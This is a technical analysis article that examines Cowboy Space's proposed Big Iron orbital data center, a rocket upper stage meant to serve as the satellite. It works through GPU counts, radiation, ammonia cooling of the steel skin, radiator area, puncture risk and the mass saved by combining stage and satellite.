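Some of the confusion may come from different ways of counting GPUs. Each Rubin GPU is a package, a single component with two large processor chips side by side. Nvidia counted the chips in 2025 and called the rack NVL144, then went back to counting packages in 2026 and called it NVL72. The rack reportedly draws about 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the chips work, and we can use that range to check both counts.

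| What counts as one GPU | GPUs in five racks | Racks needed for 792 | Power for 792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A package | 360 | 11 | 2.1 to 2.5 MW |
| A chip inside a package | 720 | 5.5 | 1.0 to 1.3 MW |

If 792 counts packages, it equals exactly 11 racks, which looks deliberate, but those racks would need more than twice the available power at their normal settings. If it counts chips, it fits the power well but leaves an odd half rack. Cowboy Space may have planned to run 11 racks at greatly reduced power, or had a different processor in mind in June, when the slides described the payload as "hardware agnostic." Customers should probably plan on 360 packages, the number in five standard racks.

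Five racks would draw between 0.95 and 1.15 megawatts. If one megawatt is all the satellite has, the racks would leave little for pumps, lasers and steering. In the June slides, the one megawatt is for the computing payload alone, so the wings would have to produce more than that, which would be another reason for their size.

It is also unclear how closely the racks will resemble those on the ground. Evertiq's *Cowboy Space raises $275M to advance orbital data centers* reports that Cowboy Space is working with Nvidia to deploy Space-1 Vera Rubin Modules, the processor modules for space that Nvidia announced in March. The satellite planned for 2027 is to carry them. Big Iron's "racks" could be cabinets full of these modules or modified versions of the standard rack. The difference matters because a standard rack is made to stand on a floor, with technicians nearby.

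### Launch loads, cold and radiation

Large rockets commonly expose their payloads to four to six times the force of gravity, strong vibration and noise. A previous-generation Nvidia rack weighs about 1,360 kilograms. At five times gravity, its mountings would have to carry the equivalent of 6.8 tonnes, and hundreds of connectors and coolant joints would have to stay tight.

Any data center bound for orbit has to survive launch, but a separate satellite travels in easier conditions. It sits under a fairing in clean, temperature-controlled air, and an adapter between it and the stage can soften the vibration. Big Iron's processors would be part of the stage, perhaps a few meters from a tank of liquid oxygen at −183 °C. Before launch, moisture would freeze on anything cold and exposed, so the racks would need insulation, heaters and a supply of dry gas.

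The tank also changes size with temperature. Stainless steel shrinks by nearly 0.3 percent between room temperature and the temperature of liquid oxygen, so a tank 10 meters long gets almost 3 centimeters shorter as it fills. Every pipe, cable and wing latch along the tank has to allow for that. The tank would expand again later, when its wall warms up to work as a radiator.

Testing is also more awkward. Rocket builders usually fire each new upper stage on the ground before flight. Cowboy Space would have to either expose its racks to that firing as well as the launch, or install them afterward and check all the joints between computer and rocket. When a rocket carries a separate satellite, the satellite team can work independently and bolt on the finished satellite.

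Radiation, by contrast, affects every orbital data center. At 700 to 1,000 kilometers, especially over the South Atlantic, a satellite passes through the lower edge of the inner Van Allen belt, a region of fast protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. Particles from solar storms also reach it near the poles, where the field gives less protection. A single particle can flip a bit in memory or trigger a latch-up, a short circuit inside a chip that can destroy it unless the power is cut quickly. Accumulated radiation also wears chips out over the years.

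The best public evidence on how modern AI chips tolerate radiation comes from Google, which tested its Trillium processors in a proton beam for Project Suncatcher, its study of data centers in orbit. Google expected shielded chips at 650 kilometers to receive about 750 rads over five years. The chips' memory began to show irregularities at about 2,000 rads, and no chip failed permanently at doses up to 15,000 rads. These results are encouraging, but Stampede would fly higher, at 850 kilometers. If the dose there is twice as large, which is a reasonable guess, the safety margin for the memory falls from 2.7 to 1.3.

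The integrated design might help a little with radiation, because the rocket's steel skin, which it needs anyway, would partly shield the racks inside. Four millimeters of steel stops about as much radiation as 11 or 12 millimeters of aluminum. Yaffe says the company has tested GPUs in its laboratory and is working with chip makers on further protection. His slides include a picture of computing hardware in a particle test, but no results.

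Data Center Frontier expects early orbital systems to concentrate on inference, in which a trained model answers questions, and on processing data from other satellites. It points out that a data center can repeat a failed inference request, whereas a fault during training can disrupt thousands of processors that have to work in step.

Chips also fail for reasons unrelated to radiation. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs and their memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. The same rate among 360 GPUs would mean about 33 interruptions a year. A restart clears many such faults, and technicians on the ground replace the parts that stay broken, but nobody would replace them in orbit. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has run commercial servers in space since 2017, but aboard the space station, where astronauts could reach them. Big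 Iron would have to keep running without its dead processors, so its output would fall with age. A leak or a failed power converter could be worse, since it might shut down a whole rack, which is a fifth of the satellite's capacity.

An integrated satellite has more ways to suffer that kind of fault. Its coolant and structure come from the rocket, so a valve that sticks after the engine burn or a tank wall that cracks during ascent could disable the computers. A separate satellite's cooling system shares no plumbing with the engine, and the satellite leaves a damaged stage behind.

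### What Reason-1 and Reason-2 can test

Cowboy Space's two demonstration satellites address some of these problems. Reason-1, a small satellite built with the manufacturer Apex, has been in orbit since 1 October. It carries a laser of more than 1.3 kilowatts, meant to beam power to a receiver on the ground. Yaffe told the FCC that, to the company's knowledge, this would be the first demonstration of power beaming from space to the ground. That could be true only of lasers, because Caltech researchers detected microwave power from an orbiting experiment in 2023.

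Reason-1 is useful for Big Iron mainly as a test of aiming. Like a satellite with a laser data link, it has to hold a narrow beam on a ground station while moving at more than 7 kilometers per second. The flight will also test how the company's optics and electronics handle launch and vacuum. Reason-1 has no AI racks, and its power is about a thousandth of what Big Iron would handle.

Reason-2 comes closer. According to the June slides, it is due to launch in the first half of 2027 to run GPUs in orbit and record how radiation affects them. The slides describe the GPUs as "duty cycled," meaning they run in bursts with pauses in between, so a small satellite can collect energy before each burst and shed the heat afterward. This is a sensible way to gather early data, but it does not test the hardest part of Big Iron's job, running at full power almost continuously for five years.

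Reason-2's orbit may also limit its results. Shared launches like Reason-1's usually go to 500 or 600 kilometers, where there is less radiation than at 850. If Reason-2 launches the same way, Cowboy Space will have to extrapolate from its measurements to Stampede's orbit.

Both satellites also launch on other companies' rockets and then deploy. Neither will vent a large propellant tank, open 60-meter wings with nitrogen or use a tank wall to cool a rack. Cowboy Space plans a ground test in summer 2027 that will fire its engine for the length of a full mission, and it can test pieces of the wings and the cooling loop in vacuum chambers. Unless the company adds another test flight, the upper stage on Big Iron's first launch will be the first to attempt the whole conversion.

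## Cooling one megawatt with the rocket's skin and ammonia

A GPU turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and it stops working if that heat has nowhere to go. Longest Path Search's blog post *Cooling in space* (2026) concludes that cooling a data center in orbit is quite possible, and the physics supports that as long as the satellite has enough radiator area. Big Iron would have to shed about a megawatt of heat, and Cowboy Space wants to do this through the rocket's steel skin. For a stage of plausible size, the skin could shed less than a fifth of that heat at temperatures the chips can tolerate, so the satellite will probably need large separate radiators as well.

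### From the chip to the skin

Cowboy Space has named only the coolant, ammonia, and the radiator, the rocket's skin, but the earlier steps can be inferred from how liquid-cooled racks work. Inside a Vera Rubin rack, metal cold plates press against the chips, and water containing antifreeze runs through narrow channels in the plates. The warm water would have to pass its heat to the ammonia. Pumps would push the ammonia through pipes along the inside of the skin, the heat would spread through the steel, and the outer surface would emit it as infrared light.

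The company could also run ammonia straight through the cold plates, which would remove one step. But cold plates are usually copper, which ammonia corrodes when traces of water and air are present, so the plates would have to be made of another metal, such as aluminum.

Heat flows only from warmer things to cooler ones, so every step uses up some temperature. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, adds the steps together:

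T(chip) = T(radiator) + ΔT(panel) + ΔT(loop) + ΔT(cold plate) + ΔT(package)

Suppose the skin averages 52 °C (325 K). If the temperature rises 5 °C across the wall and 10 °C across each of the other three steps, the chip would run at 87 °C, which is hot but workable. But the water reaching the cold plates would be above 60 °C, and Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack for supply water at up to 45 °C. To use standard racks, Cowboy Space would have to keep the skin cooler than 52 °C, so the 325 K in the calculations below is a generous assumption.

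### Why ammonia

Ammonia's low freezing point matters because the satellite's radiator can cool quickly. If the assumed skin were 2 millimeters thick and the processors stopped during a 16-minute pass through the Earth's shadow, the skin could fall from 52 °C to about 3 °C. Plain water would then be close to freezing, and could burst its pipes if the processors stayed off. Ammonia would still be about 80 °C above its freezing point.

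It also carries heat well. The flow a loop needs is

ṁ = P / (c · ΔT)

where P is the heat, c is the liquid's heat capacity and ΔT is how much the liquid warms on the way round. For a megawatt and a rise of 10 °C, this comes to about 20 kilograms of ammonia a second. If the pumps are 50 percent efficient and have to overcome two atmospheres of resistance, they would use about 14 kilowatts. Letting the ammonia boil at the hot end and condense at the skin would cut the flow to about 1 kilogram a second, because boiling absorbs so much heat. Turyshev cautions that such loops are more complicated and have more ways to fail. In weightlessness, bubbles do not rise out of the liquid, so designers need other ways to keep the two apart.

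Ammonia's drawback is that it needs about 21 atmospheres of pressure to stay liquid at 52 °C, and large rocket tanks normally hold only a few. Cowboy Space would therefore have to run the coolant through narrow pipes, which can hold high pressure without much metal, rather than fill an empty propellant tank with warm ammonia and let the wall cool it.

The International Space Station has the best record of ammonia cooling in orbit. Water loops collect heat inside the cabin because an ammonia leak there could poison the crew. Heat exchangers then pass the heat to two ammonia loops outside. Together these loops can shed up to 70 kilowatts through six folding radiators, each about 23 by 3.4 meters, while Big Iron would have to shed 14 times as much heat.

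The station's radiators have about 475 square meters of panel and emit from both faces. They shed so little heat for their size mainly because they run cold. The ammonia leaves them at about 3 °C or colder because it has to cool a cabin where people live. A data center's chips can run much hotter, so its radiators can shed much more heat per square meter.

The station's ammonia cooling system has also broken down. In July 2010 a pump failed and the station lost half of its external cooling. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. In May 2013 the crew saw white flakes of frozen ammonia drifting from a smaller loop that cools equipment for one of the solar wings. Two days later, two astronauts went out to change a pump unit. Big Iron would need spare pumps already connected, with valves to switch between them.

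### How much surface a megawatt needs

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface emits:

P = ε · σ · A · T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface emits compared with a perfect emitter, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per K⁴, A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvins. White paint has an emissivity of about 0.9. At 325 K each square meter sheds

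0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 325⁴ ≈ 570 watts

so a megawatt needs about 1,760 square meters. A skin at 40 °C, which would suit standard racks better, would need about 2,040.

The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a hotter radiator can be much smaller. In Turyshev's example, raising the temperature by 10 percent, from 350 to 385 K, reduces the area needed by about a third. But 350 K is already 77 °C, and the chip is hotter still because the temperature rises at each step between the radiator and the chip.

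A real radiator also takes heat in, from the Sun, the Earth and warm parts of its own satellite. Turyshev subtracts this heat from what each square meter emits:

A = P / (ε · η · σ · T⁴ − q)

where η is the share of the radiator's view that is open space and q is the heat that each square meter absorbs. If q is a fifth of the ideal output, the radiator has to be 25 percent larger. At two fifths it has to be 67 percent larger. With allowances of this kind, Turyshev's main example needs 2,500 square meters of radiator for one megawatt of computing.

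### The skin is too small

Cowboy Space has published the height of the whole rocket and the size of the unfolded satellite, but apparently not the diameter or length of the upper stage. A cylinder 5 meters wide and 30 meters long is a reasonable guess, and the announced thrust is a rough check on the width.

Nine engines with a combined 2.7 million pounds of thrust could lift a rocket of about 940 tonnes at a normal rate of climb, and about 870 tonnes of that would be propellant. The methane and liquid oxygen would fill roughly 1,050 cubic meters. If the tanks take up 60 to 65 meters of the 86-meter rocket, they must be about 4.6 meters across, which fits Woodburn's report that the company sized the vehicle for road transport. The 30-meter guess for the upper stage's length may be too high. ULA lists the stainless-steel Centaur upper stage of its Vulcan rocket as 5.4 by 11.7 meters, although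 Big Iron's stage also has to hold the racks and folded wings.

The side wall of the assumed cylinder has an area of π × 5 × 30, or 471 square meters. At 325 K it would emit about 270 kilowatts. To emit a megawatt it would have to reach about 450 K, or 180 °C. A wall the size of Centaur's would emit only about 113 kilowatts at 325 K.

The next table shows how much heat a 30-meter cylinder radiates at different diameters and temperatures, before subtracting the heat it absorbs. The narrowest cylinder is as wide as a Falcon 9.

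| Diameter | At 325 K (52 °C) | At 350 K (77 °C) | At 375 K (102 °C) | At 400 K (127 °C) | Temperature for 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 m | 199 kW | 267 kW | 352 kW | 456 kW | 487 K |
| 5 m | 268 kW | 361 kW | 476 kW | 616 kW | 452 K |
| 7 m | 376 kW | 505 kW | 666 kW | 862 kW | 415 K |
| 9 m | 483 kW | 650 kW | 856 kW | 1,108 kW | 390 K |

Only the 9-meter-wide cylinder at 400 K radiates a megawatt. It would be as wide as Starship, far too wide to transport by road, and hot enough to damage the chips.

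The wall also absorbs heat, which makes the shortfall worse. With its side to the Sun, the 5-meter cylinder would catch sunlight over 150 square meters, and fresh white paint absorbs about 20 percent of that sunlight. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter, and at an altitude of 850 kilometers roughly a quarter of that would reach an average patch of wall. If the solar wings lie in a plane through the middle of the cylinder, they would also intercept about 18 percent of the heat the wall radiates. In full sunlight the wings would be about as warm as the wall and would send about as much heat back to it.

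| | Heat |
|---|---|
| Wall's output at 325 K | 268 kW |
| Heat from the warm wings | −48 kW |
| Absorbed sunlight | −41 kW |
| Absorbed infrared from the Earth | −25 kW |
| Capacity left for the processors | 154 kW |

That would not cool even one of the five racks, which draw at least 190 kilowatts each.

Other designs suggest this estimate is realistic. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes chains of small computers hanging from a long cable in orbit. Each computer has a water loop and a radiator of about 2 by 3 meters, which sheds about 2 kilowatts and keeps the electronics near 80 °C. The table compares the heat shed per square meter of panel or wall.

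| Radiator | Area | Heat | Heat per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station's main loops | 475 m² | 70 kW | 150 W |
| One computer on the tether | 6 m² | 2 kW | 330 W |
| Turyshev's main example | 2,500 m² | 1 MW | 400 W |
| Assumed Big Iron skin at 325 K | 471 m² | 154 kW | 330 W |
| The same skin with the full load | 471 m² | 1 MW | 2,120 W |

Bhatt's description does not rule out other radiators besides the stage structure. In May he said that the design used all of the vehicle's mass and volume for power, cooling and computing, "including using the stage structure itself as a radiator," according to ISS Tracker.

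### Ways to shed the rest

Making the stage larger would not solve the problem. At 325 K, a cylinder 5 meters wide would have to be 112 meters long to emit a megawatt, longer than the entire rocket.

To run the skin at 180 °C, Cowboy Space would need a coolant other than ammonia and chips that could survive well above 180 °C. Ammonia cannot exist as a liquid above 132 °C at any pressure, so an ordinary liquid ammonia loop could not heat the skin to that temperature.

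A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could keep the chips cool while making the skin hot. But the electricity it uses also becomes heat that the skin has to shed. Even a perfect heat pump taking in a megawatt at 325 K would have to raise the 471-square-meter skin to about 504 K and would use another 550 kilowatts. A more realistic pump, half as efficient, would need a skin at about 567 K and 1.5 megawatts of electricity, more than the computers use. These figures leave out the heat absorbed from outside, so the pump would actually need more electricity than this.

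If the whole skin could split into curved panels and swing open, both faces would radiate heat, at best doubling the output at 325 K to about 540 kilowatts. A tank wall cannot easily do this because it must stay sealed until the engine has finished firing, and cutting it open in orbit would be new and risky. A separate outer shell could open more easily but would add metal.

Extra radiator panels are the most likely solution. Panels kept edge-on to the Sun absorb little sunlight and radiate from both faces, so at 325 K each square meter could shed roughly 860 watts, after allowing for heat from Earth and partly blocked views of space. About 1,000 square meters of panels would shed the 850 kilowatts that the skin cannot. That is twice the panel area of the station's main radiators, and the panels would have to unfold without help, with pipes or flexible joints carrying ammonia across the hinges.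 Adding them would also weaken Yaffe's argument that the skin spares the company from launching separate radiators.

*Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) suggests building radiators into the shaded backs of solar panels, but Big Iron's solar wings would be too hot to cool standard racks this way. The racks need water cooled to 45 °C, and wings in full sunlight are already at about 50 °C. Spreading a megawatt over all 9,636 square meters of Big Iron's rectangle would add only about 100 watts per square meter, but that would warm the wings by about another 7 °C. The coolant would also have to travel up to 60 meters through thin, folding structures.

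Moving the chips onto the panels would remove the need for long pipes. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of panels in a long line, each with solar cells, processors and its own radiating surface. The cooling has no moving parts because each chip's heat only has to spread across its own panel. A panel that absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight and emits from both faces settles at about 58 °C, even when all its electricity turns back into heat in the panel. Like Big Iron, this design uses one structure for several jobs, but a thin, flat panel is a much better shape for a radiator than a rocket tank. Its designers would have to custom-build almost everything, whereas Big Iron is supposed to carry Nvidia's racks.

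Cowboy Space could also run the processors below full power. *AI Infrastructure in Space*, a 2026 survey, describes cooling as an often overlooked limit on computing in orbit. It recommends software that tracks the satellite's temperature, predicts when it will enter sunlight or shadow, and slows or postpones work before the chips overheat. This would help with short peaks of heat, but if the radiator were too small for the average load, Cowboy Space would still have to reduce that load to what the radiator can shed.

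### Paint and sunlight

Bare stainless steel would make a very poor radiator. Its emissivity is typically about 0.15, and it absorbs around 45 percent of sunlight. At 325 K, the assumed cylinder would emit about 45 kilowatts and absorb about 92 kilowatts from the Sun, so it would heat up even with the computers off.

The skin therefore needs a coating that can survive launch on the outside of the rocket, exposed to rain, frost, fast-moving air and the heat of ascent. The coating also has to stay attached as the tank shrinks and expands. White paint is a practical choice, since Falcon 9 flies with it. The best radiator surfaces on satellites, thin quartz mirrors that absorb less than a tenth of sunlight, would be hard to protect during launch.

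Paint darkens in orbit under ultraviolet light and radiation. If the share of sunlight it absorbs rises from 20 to 40 percent over the satellite's life, the skin would take in another 41 kilowatts and lose more than a quarter of its useful cooling capacity.

Pointing one end of the stage at the Sun would keep direct sunlight off the side wall. The wings would then have to stand at right angles to the stage, and their warm backs could take up as much as half of the wall's view. Cowboy Space would have to weigh the lost cooling against the avoided sunlight.

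### Steel and aluminum

Stainless steel conducts heat about a tenth as well as the aluminum alloys common in satellite radiators, but this hardly matters for heat going straight through a thin wall. Even with the full megawatt passing through it, a 2-millimeter steel skin would be only about 0.3 °C warmer inside than outside.

It matters much more for heat spreading sideways from the pipes. Halfway between two pipes, the wall is cooler than at the pipes by about

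ΔT = q · d² / (8 · k · t)

where q is the heat shed per square meter, d is the distance between the pipes, k is the metal's conductivity and t is its thickness. With pipes 10 centimeters apart and a 2-millimeter wall at 325 K, the difference is about 24 °C in steel and 2 °C in aluminum. The cooler strips of steel would reduce the skin's output by around 16 percent.

Putting the pipes 5 centimeters apart would cut that loss to about 5 percent, but the stage would need more than 300 pipes, with a total length of over 9 kilometers, and any joint could leak. The tether design spreads heat across its radiators with sheets of graphite, which conduct heat very well along their surface. Cowboy Space could glue similar sheets inside the skin, but they would have to stay attached through the same cold and shaking as the paint.

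Steel suits a rocket because it is cheap, easy to weld and strong when very cold, but a radiator designer would probably choose another material.

### Punctures and leaks

Small meteoroids and debris hit satellites at many kilometers per second, and a hole in a coolant pipe can end a mission. In December 2022 a Soyuz capsule docked at the space station began spraying coolant from a hole less than a millimeter wide, and its cooling loop emptied within hours. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a meteoroid and brought the capsule home without its crew. The capsule's radiator wrapped around its body, much as Big Iron's would.

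Turyshev estimates the chance that a radiator avoids any puncture as

P₀ = exp(−φ · A · t)

where φ is the number of penetrations per square meter per year, A is the exposed area and t is the time in years. The rate depends on the orbit and the thickness of the metal. Taking one penetration a year for every 10,000 square meters as an illustration, the assumed skin would have a 21 percent chance of at least one hole in five years. A radiator of 1,760 square meters would have a 59 percent chance.

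Most holes in the skin would miss the coolant. If the pipes are 1 centimeter wide and 10 centimeters apart, they lie behind a tenth of the wall, and the chance of a punctured pipe falls to about 2 percent. The steel in front of them is also thicker than the face of a typical radiator panel. This is an advantage of using the rocket's skin that the extra panels would not share. Across 20,000 satellites, a 2 percent risk would still mean more than 400 leaks.

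A 1-millimeter hole could release tens of kilograms of ammonia an hour at these pressures. Pipes spaced 10 centimeters apart would hold about 200 kilograms, so an undivided loop could run dry in a few hours. Turyshev recommends dividing large radiators into sections that valves can shut off. Big Iron would then lose a little cooling after each puncture and could slow its processors to produce less heat, but it would need more valves and sensors and would weigh more.

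### Ammonia as a propellant

Cowboy Space has not said publicly whether the ammonia would feed the upper stage's main engine or only small thrusters. A satellite with a megawatt of electricity has good options for thrusters.

The simplest way to get thrust from ammonia is to let the gas escape through a nozzle, at about 1,000 meters per second. A resistojet heats the gas electrically, which can raise its speed to about 3,000 meters per second. An arcjet passes an electric arc through the gas and makes it faster still. In 1999 the US Air Force tested a 26-kilowatt ammonia arcjet on its ARGOS satellite, with an exhaust speed of about 7,700 meters per second and a thrust of about 2 newtons.

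Faster exhaust saves propellant. The ammonia needed for a given change in speed is

m = M · (1 − exp(−Δv / v))

where M is the satellite's starting mass, Δv is the change in speed and v is the exhaust speed. To change the speed of a 20,000-kilogram satellite by 100 meters per second, Big Iron would need about 1,900 kilograms of unheated gas, 660 kilograms in a resistojet or 260 kilograms in an arcjet. A resistojet using 100 kilowatts at 80 percent efficiency would produce about 53 newtons and finish the job in around 10 hours. Operators could free that power by slowing the computers for part of a day.

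The processors' waste heat could boil the ammonia before it reaches the thruster. Boiling takes about 1.1 megajoules per kilogram. The waste heat could not replace the electric heater, because coolant at 52 °C is far too cool to produce a fast exhaust. Boiling ammonia and venting it could also cool the computers in an emergency, but a tonne would last only about 20 minutes at a full megawatt.

Using ammonia for both cooling and propulsion means fewer kinds of tanks, valves and filling equipment. But ammonia used in a thruster can no longer replace coolant lost to a leak. The satellite would have to reserve enough for its cooling loop and for leaving orbit at the end of its life, and a serious leak could threaten both.

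## How much mass the combined design saves

Yaffe argued for Big Iron by telling Woodburn that owners of ordinary satellites are "paying for that same metal twice." According to ISS Tracker, the company argued in May that one vehicle has less redundant mass than a rocket stage plus a satellite, so more of each launch can go to power and computing.

Sharing parts saves mass, probably between 1 and 3 tonnes for a rocket that brings 20 tonnes to orbit. The radiator, Yaffe's example, contributes little of that saving.

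### A kilogram of stage displaces a kilogram of satellite

The rocket equation relates the speed a stage gains to the propellant it burns:

Δv = v · ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the stage and everything on top of it when the engine starts, and m₁ is the mass left when the engine stops. The difference between m₀ and m₁ is the propellant, mₚ. Solving for the mass that reaches orbit gives

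m₁ = mₚ / (e^(Δv/v) − 1)

If the upper stage has to add 6,500 meters per second and burns methane with an exhaust speed of 3,600 meters per second, each tonne that reaches orbit needs 5.1 tonnes of propellant, so a stage holding 102 tonnes brings 20 tonnes to orbit.

The formula fixes only the sum of the upper stage's dry mass and the payload, so each tonne added to the stage reduces the payload by a tonne. The first stage lifts the same weight either way, so it does not affect this tradeoff.

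A part that serves a second purpose saves exactly the mass of the part it replaces. If a tank wall also works as a radiator, the company doesn't have to launch separate radiator panels, but the wall weighs as much as before.

A launch-then-deploy mission might put 20 tonnes in orbit, made up of a 5-tonne upper stage and a separate 15-tonne satellite. If the stage stays in service as part of the satellite, the real gain is the mass of whatever it makes unnecessary among the other 15 tonnes. The satellite's nominal mass rises by a third, to 20 tonnes, but 5 of those tonnes are still tank and engine.

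### What Big Iron could leave out

The design eliminates separate payload adapters and satellite buses, among other things, according to Data Center Frontier. The adapter's mass is the easiest to estimate. Arianespace's standard adapters, for satellites of a few tonnes, weigh roughly 100 kilograms each, including the clamp and springs that release the satellite. An adapter for a 15-tonne satellite might weigh up to 300 kilograms.

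Structure is a larger item and harder to estimate. A satellite needs a frame stiff enough to survive launch, which is typically about a fifth of its dry mass. On a data-center satellite the share would be smaller, perhaps a tenth, or 1.5 tonnes, because so much of the mass is in the racks and wings. The stage's walls could carry much of the frame's load, but the racks would still need mountings to spread their weight across the thin steel shell.

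A separate stage and satellite would also each need a guidance computer, radios, batteries and small thrusters. The stage's set might weigh a few hundred kilograms. Much of it is built to last only hours, but Big Iron needs equipment that lasts five years, so the company would mostly drop the stage's set and keep the satellite's.

The assumed stage is 5 meters wide and 30 meters long, which gives its skin 471 square meters of emitting surface to use as a radiator. Lightweight radiator panels weigh about 5 kilograms per square meter, so a separate satellite would need 2.4 tonnes of them to match that surface if they emitted from one face only. Panels emitting from both faces would need half the area and weigh 1.2 tonnes.

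Leaving out the fairing adds much less payload than the fairing weighs. Falcon 9's fairing weighs about 1,900 kilograms, but the rocket drops it a few minutes into the flight, before reaching orbit, so each tonne of fairing reduces the payload by only roughly a tenth of a tonne. Big Iron might gain even less, since it may need covers over its folded wings.

| Part | Basis of the estimate | Saving |
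|---|---|---|
| Adapter and release system | 1 to 2% of the satellite's mass | 0.1–0.3 t |
| Duplicate structure | a third to all of a 1.5 t frame | 0.5–1.5 t |
| Avionics, batteries and thrusters | the stage's own set | 0.1–0.3 t |
| Radiator panels | 471 m² of skin, panels at 5 kg/m² | 1.2–2.4 t |
| Fairing | a tenth of 1.9 t, or nothing | 0–0.2 t |
| Total | | 1.9–4.7 t |

The combined design would save a total of 13 to 31 percent of the 15-tonne satellite's mass. A saving at the upper end would be impressive, and half of it would come from the radiator.

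### The radiator saves less than it seems to

Those radiator figures assume that both surfaces face empty space. When absorbed heat is included, the assumed skin can shed only about 154 kilowatts, while separate panels could shed about 860 watts per square meter. About 180 square meters of panels, weighing 0.9 tonnes, would therefore shed as much heat as the whole skin.

The skin also needs plumbing, which is already included in the figure of 5 kilograms per square meter for a panel. Aluminum pipe 1 centimeter across with a 1-millimeter wall weighs about 76 grams per meter. Running it along the skin every 10 centimeters would take 4.7 kilometers of pipe, weighing 360 kilograms. Spacing it every 5 centimeters would spread the heat better but double the weight to 720 kilograms. Subtracting the pipe leaves a net saving of 0.2 to 0.5 tonnes on the radiator and reduces the total saving for the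 whole vehicle to between 0.9 and 2.8 tonnes.

How much mass the skin saves depends on the radiators it replaces. Forethought puts radiators of the space station's generation at about 13 watts per kilogram. If only those were available, replacing 154 kilowatts of them would save 12 tonnes, and Yaffe's argument would be very strong. But Forethought also estimates that carbon-fiber panels could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. The 5-kilogram panels above are at the bottom of that range. Nobody has yet deployed such radiators at the scale of a data center. Big Iron would need them anyway, and the lighter they get, the less mass the skin saves.

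### Steel that stays aboard

A tank wall has to be thick enough to hold its pressure. For a cylinder the thickness is

t = p · r / σ

where p is the pressure, r is the radius and σ is the stress the metal can safely carry. At three atmospheres, a radius of 2.5 meters and a working stress of 750 megapascals, which is reasonable for hard-rolled stainless steel, the wall has to be 1 millimeter thick. A skin of 471 square meters would then weigh 3.7 tonnes. At 2 millimeters, the thickness assumed in the cooling calculations, it would weigh 7.4 tonnes, more than the entire stage in the worked example.

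Rocket designers want the thinnest wall that is strong enough, but a thicker wall makes a better radiator. With a 1-millimeter wall, Cowboy Space would have to put the pipes about 7 centimeters apart to match a 2-millimeter wall with pipes every 10 centimeters.

Only part of the stage's skin would also serve as tank wall. The 102 tonnes of methane and oxygen in the example would fill about 123 cubic meters, which would fit in a tank 5 meters wide and about 8 meters long. The other 22 meters of a 30-meter stage would enclose the racks and some of the folded equipment. On an ordinary rocket, this equipment would ride under the fairing. On Big Iron, if the steel skin continues over it, about 2.7 tonnes of extra steel would go all the way to orbit. Some of that steel would serve as the satellite's frame, which the table already counts as a saving. The rest would be added mass, and it could cancel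 everything the design saves elsewhere.

Adding skin just for cooling would not make sense either. A square meter of 1-millimeter steel weighs 7.9 kilograms and, as part of the assumed cylinder, sheds about 330 watts, or 41 watts per kilogram. The lightweight panels shed about 170 watts per kilogram. Steel is worth using as a radiator where the rocket needs a wall anyway, which suggests a short stage with large separate panels. A bare 8-meter tank has only about 126 square meters of side wall.

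The shape is part of the problem because a cylinder encloses a lot of volume with little metal, which suits a tank, but a radiator needs as much exposed surface as possible.

The stage would also carry an idle engine. SpaceX's Merlin, which is roughly the right size for an upper stage, weighs about half a tonne. A launch-then-deploy mission also carries an engine to orbit, so the engine does not change the mass budget up to that point. But a separate satellite then leaves the engine and tanks behind, while Big Iron would have to push them through every maneuver for five years.

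The largest maneuver would probably be the last one, lowering one side of the 850-kilometer orbit to 50 kilometers, which takes a speed change of about 220 meters per second. With ammonia leaving an electrically heated thruster at 3,000 meters per second, this would use about 70 kilograms of propellant for each tonne of vehicle, or 350 kilograms for the 5-tonne stage. A discarded stage needs nearly as much propellant to deorbit, so this maneuver would put Cowboy Space at very little disadvantage to an operator that disposes of its upper stages properly.

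### What "more than 15,000 kilograms" counts

The published figures do not clearly separate the rocket's mass from the satellite's. ISS Tracker gives May's 20,000 to 25,000 kilograms as "payload capacity to orbit," but Universe Magazine and SatNews (2026) give the same range as the weight of each satellite. SatNews, in a profile of Yaffe, attributes the figure to the company's FCC application. October's figure could also be read either way.

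Via Satellite describes the upper stage itself as the payload, which would make "payload capacity" and "satellite mass" the same number. But customers of Big Iron Express want to know how much of their own equipment they can bring, which is a good reason to quote a payload capacity that excludes the stage's mass.

The two announcements may be consistent if the October figure excludes the stage. A stage with a dry mass of 5 to 10 tonnes would bring the total to 20 to 25 tonnes. The company has not published the stage's dry mass, so this is an inference, but 5 to 10 tonnes is plausible. The steel skin alone would weigh 3.7 to 7.4 tonnes at the assumed size, and less if the stage is shorter.

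Big Iron would also be surprisingly inefficient for its thrust if it could bring only 15 tonnes to orbit, including its upper stage. Falcon 9 has carried about 14 tonnes of Starlink satellites to a low sun-synchronous orbit while landing its first stage on a ship, which makes about 18 tonnes in orbit with its 4-tonne upper stage. Big Iron would have 1.58 times the thrust, so with similar efficiency it should bring about 28 tonnes to the same orbit, or 26 tonnes to 850 kilometers. If the first stage flew back to the launch site, the total might drop to around 20 tonnes.

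The simpler explanation is that the design changed. isstracker.pl's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers* describes the rockets as still in the design stage, and SatNews notes that Cowboy Space acknowledges in its FCC application that the satellite design is unfinished. First rockets also tend to gain weight during development, so "more than 15,000" may be a conservative estimate.

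### Can a megawatt fit into 15 tonnes?

Another way to test the figures is to add up the main parts. The racks weigh 6.8 tonnes in total if each weighs as much as one from Nvidia's previous generation. For the wings, a good benchmark is NASA's Lucy probe. Its two round solar wings weigh about 77 kilograms each and together produce about 18 kilowatts near the Earth, or 117 watts per kilogram. The space station's newer roll-out arrays each weigh about 340 kilograms and produce 20 kilowatts, or about 60 watts per kilogram.

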